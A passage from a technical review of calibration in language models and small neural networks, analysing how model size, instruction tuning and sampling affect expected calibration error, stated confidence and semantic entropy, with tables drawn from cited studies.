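The numbers don't require that reading. If a model is right 25% of the time at every level of confidence, and its confidence never falls below 25%, then

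$$\mathrm{ECE} = \text{average confidence} - 0.25.$$

A model with an average confidence of 45% would have an ECE of 0.20, and one with an average of 30% would have an ECE of 0.05. Neither model's confidence would distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The falling ECE is an improvement, since the larger models are less confident when they guess. But a model can lower its ECE by spreading its probability more evenly on every question, without being more confident on the questions it answers correctly.

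Zhu and colleagues also followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model through training. Its next-token ECE settled at a low level early on, while its accuracy kept rising, so a model can be well calibrated on ordinary text long before its accuracy stops improving. Among other model families, calibration improved steadily with size in Llama 2, OPT and FLAN-T5, but some of the original LLaMA models did not fit this trend.

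### Longer answers

Most questions need an answer of more than one token, so the token probabilities have to be combined. *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) used their geometric mean. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each then give a confidence of 0.9, although the probability of the whole sequence is 0.35. The geometric mean stops long answers from getting tiny scores, but it is not the probability of any particular event, and ordinary training does not push it to match accuracy.

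They tested models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters on eight tasks. The table averages their ECE results by the length of the answer.

| Model | Phrases | Sentences | Paragraphs and lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 0.056 | 0.052 | – |
| GPT-J (6B) | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.211 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.136 | 0.114 | 0.167 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.181 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.109 | 0.126 | 0.179 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.168 |
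| Llama 2 13B | 0.109 | 0.098 | 0.162 |

In the LLaMA family, larger models did better on phrases but not on longer answers. Similarly, Cao and colleagues measured only a weak effect of size on entropy calibration in ordinary prose. The pattern didn't hold for Llama 2, where the larger model was slightly better at all three lengths.

The LLaMA comparison is also flawed because Liu and colleagues compressed the 30-billion-parameter model's weights to about four bits each to fit it on one GPU. On trivia questions, the more confident half of its answers was right 46% of the time, compared with 56% for the 13-billion-parameter model. We would expect the larger model to know more trivia, so the compression or some other difference may have affected its calibration too.

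GPT2-XL, the smallest model, had the lowest average ECE on both phrases and sentences. Liu and colleagues conclude that it is better calibrated than the larger models, though they note that it is less accurate. On questions that people had typed into Google, only 6.2% of the more confident half of GPT2-XL's answers were right, so it could get a low ECE just by having low confidence throughout.

GPT2-XL's Brier score on those questions was 0.055. If the less confident half of its answers was no more accurate than the other half, its overall accuracy was between 3.1% and 6.2%. Assigning that overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer would give a Brier score between 0.030 and 0.058. GPT2-XL therefore did little better than this constant confidence, and possibly worse. Its low ECE shows that it avoided overconfidence, which is useful, but not that its confidence distinguished correct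 answers from incorrect ones.

### Instruction tuning

All the models in the previous table are base models. Liu and colleagues also tested Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA 13B trained on conversations, and its ECE was higher on seven of the eight tasks. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat versions on seven tasks. At every size tested, the tuned models had a higher average ECE than the base models they came from. As size increased, the difference in accuracy shrank or reversed, but the difference in calibration remained.

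To explain this, He and colleagues separate a model's uncertainty about the answer from its uncertainty about how to reply. A model might answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, or it might begin with a sentence. If y is a lettered answer to question x, and F is the format in which the model replies directly with a letter, then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x).$$

A comparison of model sizes can come out differently depending on whether the prompt includes solved examples and whether the researcher rescales the probabilities of the answer letters to add up to one. Suppose a base model gives the letter B a probability of 14%, and all four letters together 20%. Its raw confidence in B is 14%, but its rescaled confidence is 70%. He et al. used the raw probability, and without solved examples the base models looked badly underconfident. With five examples in the prompt,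 the models learned to reply with a letter and became well calibrated, and the improvement was especially large in the bigger models.

Examples in the prompt didn't help the tuned models in the same way. These models already tended to reply with a letter, and they were overconfident in their choice.

#### Which stage of tuning does the damage

He and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B agree with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. Fine-tuning on example answers left confidence unchanged, and DPO raised it sharply. In a series based on LLaMA 7B, confidence rose during both fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that followed. Zhu and colleagues also started from LLaMA 7B but found no significant further harm to calibration from reinforcement learning. They trained only a small set of added weights at that stage, which may explain the difference. Such training also harmed calibration less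 than full fine-tuning in their other experiments, and training on varied conversations written by people harmed it less than training on synthetic ones.

Lowering confidence by a fixed factor improves calibration, but the right factor varies. Kadavath and colleagues applied a temperature of 2.5 to a model trained with reinforcement learning, which largely corrected its calibration on three tests. For one tuned model, He and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each of seven tasks and got values from 1.25 to 3.62.

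#### Current open models

Instruction tuning also worsens calibration in newer model families. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU. On average, instruction tuning raised ECE by 0.131. Putting the question in the chat format, with marked turns for the user and the assistant, added another 0.027.

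They also found that tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when the user supplied it. P(True) was 0.158 higher on average. This difference was smaller in the larger model in all three families. For example, it fell from 0.312 to 0.158 in Gemma 3 and from 0.134 to 0.110 in Llama 3.1.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) examined how tuning changes answer probabilities in up to 20 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one answer letter for almost every question, so their confidence hardly varied. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, gpt-oss and Magistral had the same problem, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out. The differences were more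 closely related to the developer than to the size of the model.

### Whether larger models are still better calibrated under equal conditions

Most of the apparent benefit of size in instruction-tuned models comes from higher accuracy. If a model gives every answer 100% confidence, its ECE equals its error rate, so its ECE falls if it makes fewer mistakes. As a rough check, the last column of the table uses results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues to divide each chat model's ECE by its error rate. A model with complete confidence in every answer would have a value of 1.

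| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Chat accuracy | Chat ECE | Chat ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 69.1% | 0.167 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 79.3% | 0.109 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 73.0% | 0.242 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 83.2% | 0.137 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 58.1% | 0.421 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 74.5% | 0.245 | 0.96 |

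From the smaller to the larger chat model, ECE falls by 35% to 43%, but the ratio falls by only 3% to 9%. The larger models are wrong less often, but they are nearly as overconfident relative to their error rate. The ratio differs much more between families than between sizes. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe an ECE that pools all four options. Complete confidence would then give only half the error rate, so the Gemma figures suggest that they in fact scored the top answer.)

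Nakkiran and colleagues found much the same when they measured confidence over the meanings of answers. In their overconfident models, calibration error had little relation to accuracy, except that it could not exceed the error rate.

Base models show less of a trend. ECE fell by 0.009 in Llama 3.1 and 0.003 in Qwen3, and rose by 0.041 in Gemma 3. The test also seems to have been small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report are whole multiples of 1/285, as they would be if the test used five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With 285 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so the two small improvements could easily be due to chance.

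The format matters here too. When the same base models judged whether a given answer was true, the ECE of P(True) fell from 0.191 in the smaller Llama model to 0.027 in the larger one. It fell only from 0.164 to 0.133 in Qwen3 and rose from 0.021 to 0.043 in Gemma 3, so testing only Llama would have overstated the benefit of size.

The best evidence for an effect of size at equal accuracy is still Zhu and colleagues' MMLU result. Larger Pythia models were less overconfident, although every model's accuracy was close to chance. But rescaling each model's confidence with a single temperature might remove much of that difference. Minderer and colleagues compare image classifiers before and after temperature scaling because a general excess or lack of confidence can hide other trends. Scaling can also narrow the differences between text models. On Desai and Durrett's three original tasks, the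 ECE of BERT and RoBERTa differed by 0.004 to 0.007 before scaling and by 0.003 or less afterward.

The ECE results may also overstate how much size affects a model's ability to rank its answers by confidence. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compared five model configurations on three datasets, taking confidence from each model's evaluation of its own answers. Accuracy rose with parameter count, but a ranking-based measure of confidence stayed within a narrow range. The most accurate model didn't score highest on that measure on any dataset.

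The claim that larger base models are better calibrated is best supported for short factual answers, where Zhu and colleagues found a strong effect across the Pythia family. It has little support for next-token prediction on familiar text, where Pythia-70M was nearly as well calibrated as a model with about 600 times as many non-embedding parameters.

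## Stated confidence and disagreement among samples

Many commercial services don't reveal a model's answer probabilities, so their users can judge its uncertainty only from its stated confidence and the disagreement among its samples.

### Stated confidence hardly changes with size

Shen tested eleven models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets.

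The table covers two of the three model families. The "Sum" columns add ECE to accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, the sum equals its average stated confidence. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit on that average.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC sum | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.337 | 0.497 | 0.834 | 0.224 | 0.631 | 0.855 |
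| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.665 | 0.210 | 0.875 | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.750 | 0.229 | 0.979 | 0.590 | 0.389 | 0.979 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.879 | 0.043 | 0.922 | 0.692 | 0.211 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.918 | 0.023 | 0.941 | 0.785 | 0.129 | 0.914 |
| Gemma3-1B | 0.255 | 0.687 | 0.942 | 0.237 | 0.675 | 0.912 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.726 | 0.224 | 0.950 | 0.412 | 0.541 | 0.953 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.892 | 0.068 | 0.960 | 0.671 | 0.262 | 0.933 |

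From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, accuracy on ARC rises by 0.581 and ECE falls by 0.474, so their sum rises by only 0.107. The larger models are better calibrated because their accuracy has risen towards a confidence level that was already high in the smallest model, not because they are more cautious.

Models of different sizes also have similar ECEs when their accuracy is similar. Qwen2.5-1.5B gets 66.5% of the ARC questions right, with an ECE of 0.210. Qwen2.5-7B gets 69.2% of the harder TruthfulQA questions right, with an ECE of 0.211.

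Larger models may still be better at ranking their answers by stated confidence. In the Qwen family, AUROC rises from 0.522 to 0.655 on ARC and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA. Gemma improves only on TruthfulQA, and Llama stays close to chance on both sets from 1 to 8 billion parameters. All of these scores are too low for a system to rely on stated confidence alone.

Shen also proves that temperature scaling cannot calibrate a model that always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time. Dividing a logit by a positive number can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so the model's ECE stays above 0.5 minus its accuracy. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA, that limit is 0.276, and the best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283. A correction that can also shift the scores up or down reduced the ECE to 0.060 but left the AUROC unchanged.

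Small models often favour one answer position, which can distort such tests. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose A would have got a perfect score. Shen shuffled the options before testing.

#### Open questions and other prompts

The pattern also appears outside multiple-choice tests. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions and, after each answer, asked them to state their confidence as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95% or higher. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and all seven models failed a preregistered validity test. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated a confidence below 50%.

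A scale of ten verbal categories gave worse results. The accuracy of five models fell from at least 59% with the percentage prompt to below 5%. Cacioli tested only these two prompts and always took the model's most likely output, so a different prompt might give better results with the same models.

Other ways of asking seem to help. In Cacioli (2026), *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Gemma 1B and 12B both withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones by 18.3 percentage points, and Gemma 27B did so by 16.7 points. The gap rose with size in the GPT-5.4 family, from 17.1 to 27.7 points, and fell in Qwen, from 30.1 points at 80 billion parameters to 11.2 at 480 billion. This part of the test had only 90 questions and each model took it once, so the smaller differences could easily be noise. The largest of the three Qwen models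 was also the only coding model among them.

P(True) does not rely on a written confidence number. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) reports P(True) AUROCs on MMLU of 0.669 for a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, 0.622 for GPT-4.1 and 0.506 for the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 scored higher than Ministral, 0.708 to 0.572.

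### What the stated number leaves out

The poor results could mean that small models have little information about their own errors, or that they have this information but their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several signals from Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions, 57.2% of which the model answered correctly.

| Signal | AUROC |
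|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Entropy of the first answer token | 0.701 |
| Probes at six combinations of layer and token | 0.619 to 0.837 |
| Ten samples per question | 0.999 |

The best probe read a middle layer at the last token of the answer. Cacioli fitted the probes on 2,000 other questions, so they had not simply memorised the test. At this size, then, the model's activations carry a good deal of information about whether an answer is right, and very little of it appears in the stated number. (The study's main purpose was to train the model to state better confidence, and the version registered in advance failed.)

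The score behind the 0.999 appears to be the number of *correct* answers among the ten samples, which can't be counted without the answer key. The 0.999 shows that Gemma 3 4B is consistently right or consistently wrong. On the 2,000 other questions, all ten samples were right for 48.2% and all ten were wrong for 36.5%. A user without the key can see only whether the samples agree, so the 0.999 is little evidence of how well agreement would work as a confidence signal.

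### Signal-detection measures of self-knowledge

Comparisons of self-knowledge across model sizes have to separate it from accuracy. Signal detection theory distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to tell one's successes from one's failures. Its standard measure of the second ability is meta-d′, the task sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual task sensitivity, d′, gives a measure of efficiency.

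The calculation needs a task with two alternatives, such as "signal" and "no signal". Open questions have no such choice, so Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, replaces meta-d′ with a ratio from information theory:

$$\text{meta-}I = \frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right when only the model's overall accuracy is known, and I is the amount by which the confidence score reduces that uncertainty. The two calibrated models in the earlier example were both right 42% of the time, so H is 0.98 bits for each. The ratio I/H is 0 for the model with constant confidence. For the model that stated either 90% or 10%, I is 0.51 bits and the ratio is 0.52.

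The study tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 questions at seven temperatures. It measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens rather than as a stated number. On TriviaQA at a temperature of 1, the ratio ranged from 0.151 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.300 for the Llama 3 8B base model, and AUROC ranged from 0.760 to 0.847. Cacioli's study of stated confidence included three of these models, and no model's AUROC on TriviaQA questions exceeded 0.683. The two studies used different temperatures and prompts, but the gap is another sign that these models' stated confidence leaves out information that their token probabilities contain.

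Earlier versions of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, which would have been encouraging for small models. Cacioli withdrew the claim in July 2026 after finding that the automatic scorer often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. With better scoring, the rank correlation between accuracy and the ratio went from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and to zero on a second question set. With only four models, a correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction occurs by chance one time in three.

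The same fault could easily create a false size effect, because models of different sizes may write different amounts. Anyone comparing confidence across sizes should check a sample of the scores by hand.

### Token entropy and semantic entropy in small models

Mudgal (2026) argues in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* that token probabilities stop being useful in models below 3 billion parameters, and that disagreement among samples can replace them. Mudgal paired four small models (SmolLM2-360M, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma3-1B) with larger models in seven combinations and tested each pair on five sets of questions.

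Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are at each step, averaged over the answer. Mudgal reports that it was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and question set, for right and wrong answers alike. Semantic entropy came from five samples per question. If $q_c$ is the share of samples that give answer c, then

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c.$$

Semantic entropy is 0 bits when all five answers are identical and 2.32 bits when all five differ. When it was high, the system passed the question to the larger model. This raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points and was the best of seven methods in 13 of the 35 combinations, while the small model on its own was best in 11.

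Gemma3-1B was the exception. Its semantic entropy was near zero on every question set because it repeated the same answers, including wrong ones. Passing questions on never improved its accuracy.

#### Problems with the result

The two entropy measurements are hard to reconcile. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but its five samples were D, A, B, D and C, which give a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Mudgal says the token entropy is low because small models give each token a probability above 99.9%. But the samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95, which limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. A token with a probability of 99.9% would have been the only candidate, so all five samples would have been identical.

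Averaging over a long answer can't explain the zero entropy either. Answers had at most 128 tokens, so a spread of 1.92 bits over the final answers implies an average of at least 0.015 bits per token. The single answer and the five samples probably came from different settings or prompts, or the entropy calculation has an error. Recording the raw probabilities at the answer letter, before any temperature or top-p adjustment, would settle the question.

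The 35 combinations also include only four different small models, so there are only 20 distinct pairs of small model and question set. Each combination has 20 to 50 questions, and Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varies from 25% to 45% between runs. Several accuracies on WinoGrande are between 0% and 8%. Each WinoGrande question has two options, so guessing would give about 50%, and the software probably failed to read the answers.

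Higher accuracy after passing questions to a better model doesn't prove that semantic entropy picked the right questions. For SmolLM2-360M on one question set, the system sent 80% of the questions to a much better model, which would have helped even if it had chosen them at random. Mudgal doesn't compare the method with random choice.

Mudgal did not measure token entropy in larger models for comparison either. Müller and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters also put nearly all their probability on one answer letter. If Mudgal's low token entropies are real, instruction tuning could explain them as well as small size could.

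#### A better-controlled test

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested Gemma3-1B, the model that failed in Mudgal's study. They gave it 250 grade-school mathematics problems, let it write out its working and took ten samples per problem. It answered 37.2% correctly. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.647 for the average token log-probability. On 150 new problems, its AUROC was 0.863.

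The failure in Mudgal's study therefore isn't a fixed property of the model. The difference may arise because samples can diverge at many points in written working but at only one when the answer is a single letter. The token probabilities gave a weak signal, which counts against the claim that they are useless at this size.

Pishehvar and colleagues checked whether semantic entropy was only detecting hard questions. On the mathematics problems, the number of steps in the reference solution predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.649, so semantic entropy added information beyond difficulty. It did not on a set of artificial arithmetic questions, where semantic entropy scored 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs and a simple rule based on the number of digits and operations scored 0.839 and 0.830.

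Their results also show that small tests can mislead. Token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.857 in a pilot with 15 questions, but 0.431 with 96 questions. Drawing new samples for the same 96 questions changed the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.037, so Mudgal's cells of 20 to 50 questions can reveal only very large effects.

Five samples were enough on the mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.865, while three gave 0.791.

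#### Repeated errors in larger models

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) summarises earlier work that drew fifteen samples per question and separated errors shared by all the samples from errors that varied between them. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the shared ones. Shared errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

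Large models make many errors that repeat across samples. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the questions where at least 80% of its samples agreed, and a much smaller "nano" model was wrong on 50%. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checked a handful of trivia errors by hand. A DeepSeek model repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra samples, and Claude Sonnet repeated two of its eight.

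Agreement among samples is a useful signal when a model's wrong answers vary from sample to sample. That depends on the question as much as on the model, so the signal does not steadily improve with size. On TruthfulQA, where models have often learned the same misconceptions as people, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

### Stated confidence in frontier models

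Much larger models also state high confidence. The models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) stated 88% confidence on average, which is within the range of Shen's small models. Llama 3.1 8B was the most overconfident, and the paper attributes this to its size. Lower accuracy at a similar stated confidence would also make a model more overconfident.

However, stated confidence can vary with model size within a family. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) found that models of 7 and 13 billion parameters had an average stated confidence of about 99%, while the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family was underconfident.

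Some recent frontier models barely vary their stated confidence on an unfamiliar task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six of them on identifying a teenager's writing. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Confidence correlated weakly with correctness for Claude Fable 5 (0.12) and negatively for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant (2026) gave 15 frontier models a more conventional test of 200 questions. The best Brier score was 0.103, and several other models did worse than a baseline that ignores the question, despite reasonable accuracy.

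#### Self-knowledge or a shared sense of difficulty

When stated confidence predicts success, it may reflect something specific to that model, or only how hard the question is for any model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate these explanations by testing 20 models on six sets of questions. Before each question, they asked the model whether it could answer correctly, yes or no.

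The researchers assumed that a model says yes when its hidden confidence level exceeds a cut-off, which differs between models. They then estimated how strongly the hidden levels were correlated across models. On factual questions, one common factor explained most of the variation. The models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If stated confidence reflects ability, the model that is more confident about a question should do better on it. On SQuAD, a set of factual questions, the average correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.037, and it disappeared when they compared only models of similar accuracy.

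The models' shared estimate of difficulty was not very accurate either. On SQuAD, its correlation with actual difficulty was 0.59, but this fell to 0.23 without the questions that nearly all models got right, got wrong or rated alike. The average confidence of all 20 models often predicted an individual model's successes better than that model's own confidence did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the average had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.622 for Haiku's own confidence over 20 samples.

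Small models may share such a signal too. In Cacioli's study of stated confidence, the seven models' average confidence in a question correlated with its difficulty at 0.50, although each model's own confidence was nearly constant.

Among models of similar accuracy, the pairwise effect persisted only on one set of mathematics problems, where it came from pairs in which one model had been trained to reason at length and the other had not. The models with this training often solved the problem while considering whether they could, so their confidence reflected an actual attempt.

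That may explain why other studies find more self-knowledge. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) examined confidence in individual attempts by four models on nine benchmarks. Stated confidence separated successful attempts from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.74 when question difficulty was held constant. A model that has made an attempt can draw on how it went, whereas Moran and Whiting wanted a judgement that didn't depend on an attempt. The yes-or-no replies they collected, taken once at a temperature of zero, would also miss small differences in confidence.

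*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found a weak effect of the same kind in factual recall. On questions about obscure people and things, models' confidence was slightly higher when they had recalled the fact in an earlier test, but earlier recall explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence.

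## Evidence from models below about twenty million parameters

Pythia-70M is the smallest language model with a measured calibration error so far. Below about 20 million parameters there is little evidence, and little of it comes from language models. There appear to be no published calibration measurements for Pythia-14M, Pythia-31M or the TinyStories models, which are tiny networks trained on children's stories. Researchers have instead measured some compact story-writing models, a few text classifiers, a large set of image networks, and transformers trained on artificial tasks whose correct probabilities can be calculated.

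### What such small models can write

*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) showed that a few million parameters are enough for simple English if the training text is simple too. Eldan and Li used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate short stories with a vocabulary that a three- or four-year-old would usually understand. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, wrote several paragraphs with almost perfect grammar and a mostly consistent plot. GPT-2 Small, which is more than ten times as large but trained on web text, rarely stays coherent for more than a few words. The models trained on the stories needed fewer parameters for good grammar than for consistency.

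Researchers can usefully test a TinyStories model's calibration only on material that its training stories cover. They can have it predict the next word of an unfamiliar story, or complete a sentence whose last word depends on what came before. If Lily has lost her ball and her mother asks what she is looking for, the right answer is "ball", and the output layer gives the probability of that word directly. A school science test would be pointless because the stories don't cover the answers, so the model could only guess. Pythia-14M trained on far more varied text, so researchers could also give it the test that Zhu and colleagues used on larger Pythia models, which was to predict names in Wikipedia articles.

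*Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) reports the closest published measurement. It compares ordinary compact transformers with ones whose hidden units draw their values from learned distributions, all trained on pairs of writing prompts and stories. With 2,000 examples, the ordinary model had a next-token expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060 and an accuracy of 15.3%, while the variational model had an ECE of 0.044 and an accuracy of 17.5%.

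At such low accuracy, as with GPT2-XL, a low ECE doesn't show that a model's confidence is informative. The models also may not be very small once their embeddings are counted, because they use a fixed GPT-style embedding table, and even the smallest GPT-2 table has 38.6 million weights. With so little text, they can also overfit. When Ruffenach trained on about 20,000 examples, the ordinary model's loss on held-out stories was lowest after three passes and then rose. Carrell and colleagues' argument implies that overconfidence should start to grow at that point.

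### Image networks from 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters

The most systematic measurements at this scale come from image classifiers. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained 90 networks on CIFAR-100, at 18 sizes with five random seeds each. They used two families of network, ScaleCNN, which is a plain convolutional design, and MobileNetV2, which is meant for efficient use on small devices. Within each family they changed only the width and kept the depth and training settings fixed. The table shows some of their results.

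| Family | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleCNN | 22,000 | 41.7% | 0.013 |
| ScaleCNN | 80,000 | 56.7% | 0.037 |
| ScaleCNN | 307,000 | 66.5% | 0.073 |
| ScaleCNN | 1.2 million | 71.8% | 0.110 |
| ScaleCNN | 2.7 million | 73.8% | 0.102 |
| ScaleCNN | 4.7 million | 75.3% | 0.082 |
| MobileNetV2 | 214,000 | 51.9% | 0.016 |
| MobileNetV2 | 816,000 | 63.2% | 0.038 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.4 million | 67.0% | 0.053 |
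| MobileNetV2 | 5.1 million | 69.3% | 0.058 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 million | 70.0% | 0.059 |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.8 million | 70.2% | 0.072 |

The smallest network in each family has the lowest ECE. In MobileNetV2, ECE keeps rising as the networks get larger, as the findings of Guo and colleagues would suggest. In ScaleCNN, it peaks at 1.2 million parameters and then falls.

Memorisation probably explains most of the rise. Every network trained on the same 50,000 images 200 times. The largest ScaleCNN ended with a training loss of 0.028, equivalent to a typical probability of about 97% for the correct class, yet it misclassified 24.7% of new images. The smallest network had too few weights to memorise the training set. The last size increase in MobileNetV2 looks like pure overfitting, since doubling the parameters raised accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points but raised ECE by 0.013. Memorisation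 doesn't explain why ECE falls in the largest ScaleCNNs. Their higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence, but that probably explains only part of the fall, since between 1.2 and 4.7 million parameters the error rate drops by 12% and ECE by 25%.

The trend, like the one in Guo and colleagues' networks, may not carry over to a language model trained in a single pass. Even among these small networks, parameter count is not the main influence on calibration. ScaleCNN has an ECE of 0.110 at 1.2 million parameters, while a MobileNetV2 with 1.5 million has an ECE of 0.045.

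#### Is the smallest network really calibrated?

Alnemari and colleagues warn against reading much into the smallest network's ECE of 0.013. They attribute it mainly to the match between the network's average confidence (0.425) and its accuracy (41.7%). These averages can match even when confidence gives no useful information about individual pictures, as in the earlier example of a model with constant confidence.

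The warning seems too strong here. Matching average confidence and accuracy doesn't guarantee a low ECE, because a network could be overconfident on half its answers and underconfident on the other half. Alnemari and colleagues used 15 bins, so an ECE of 0.013 means that confidence and accuracy differ by an average of 1.3 percentage points within the bins. This could still be trivial if nearly all the predictions fell in one bin, but they evidently don't, since the network's average confidence is 0.57 when it is right and 0.32 when it is wrong.

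That difference allows a rough estimate of how useful the confidence is. For a calibrated model with accuracy a, the improvement in Brier score over a constant confidence is

$$a(1-a)\,(\bar c_{\text{right}} - \bar c_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where the two averages are its confidence on right and wrong answers. Here it is 0.243 × 0.25, or about 0.06, so the Brier score would be about 0.18 instead of 0.24. A network of 22,000 parameters therefore seems to have modest but real information about its own errors.

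The 1.2-million-parameter network, by contrast, has an average confidence of 0.83 and an accuracy of 71.8%. This difference accounts for essentially all of its ECE, so the network must be overconfident across nearly the whole confidence range.

The overall figures may still hide problems in particular classes. The smallest ScaleCNN classified 78% of pictures correctly in its five easiest classes but only 10% in its five hardest, compared with 94% and 53% for the largest. Small networks also get partly different pictures wrong than large ones do. Of the pictures that the smallest or largest ScaleCNN got wrong, only 35% were wrong for both, compared with 70% for two training runs of the smallest. Much of this drop reflects the smallest network's extra mistakes, since the overlap between sizes would be only 42% even if it had missed every picture the largest missed.

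### Text encoders from 17 million to 1 billion parameters

Smaller models also had a lower ECE in a recent text experiment. In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) trained six encoders (models that process text but don't generate it) to choose from a list of options, such as possible topics for a message or tools for a request. On a public suite of 37 benchmarks, ECE rose from 0.076 in the 17-million-parameter model, the only one of the six below 20 million, to 0.158 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

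At the same time, the larger models ranked their errors better, according to Stekel. The area under the risk–coverage curve fell from 0.29 to 0.16. This curve shows a model's error rate when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, for every share of questions from none to all. The area under the curve is the average of these error rates, so lower is better.

This measure also improves when a model simply gets more questions right. If confidence is useless, the area equals the overall error rate. With a perfect ranking and an error rate of e, it is

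$$e + (1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

A model that is wrong half the time can therefore score from 0.50 with a useless ranking to 0.15 with a perfect one. For a model that is wrong 30% of the time, the range is 0.30 to 0.05. The larger encoders were much more accurate on the suite, so part of the fall in score from 0.29 to 0.16 must come from accuracy. An AUROC would show how much of the fall comes from better ranking.

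#### How calibration and discrimination can diverge

A model can have worse calibration but better ranking, since only calibration depends on the actual values of the confidence scores.

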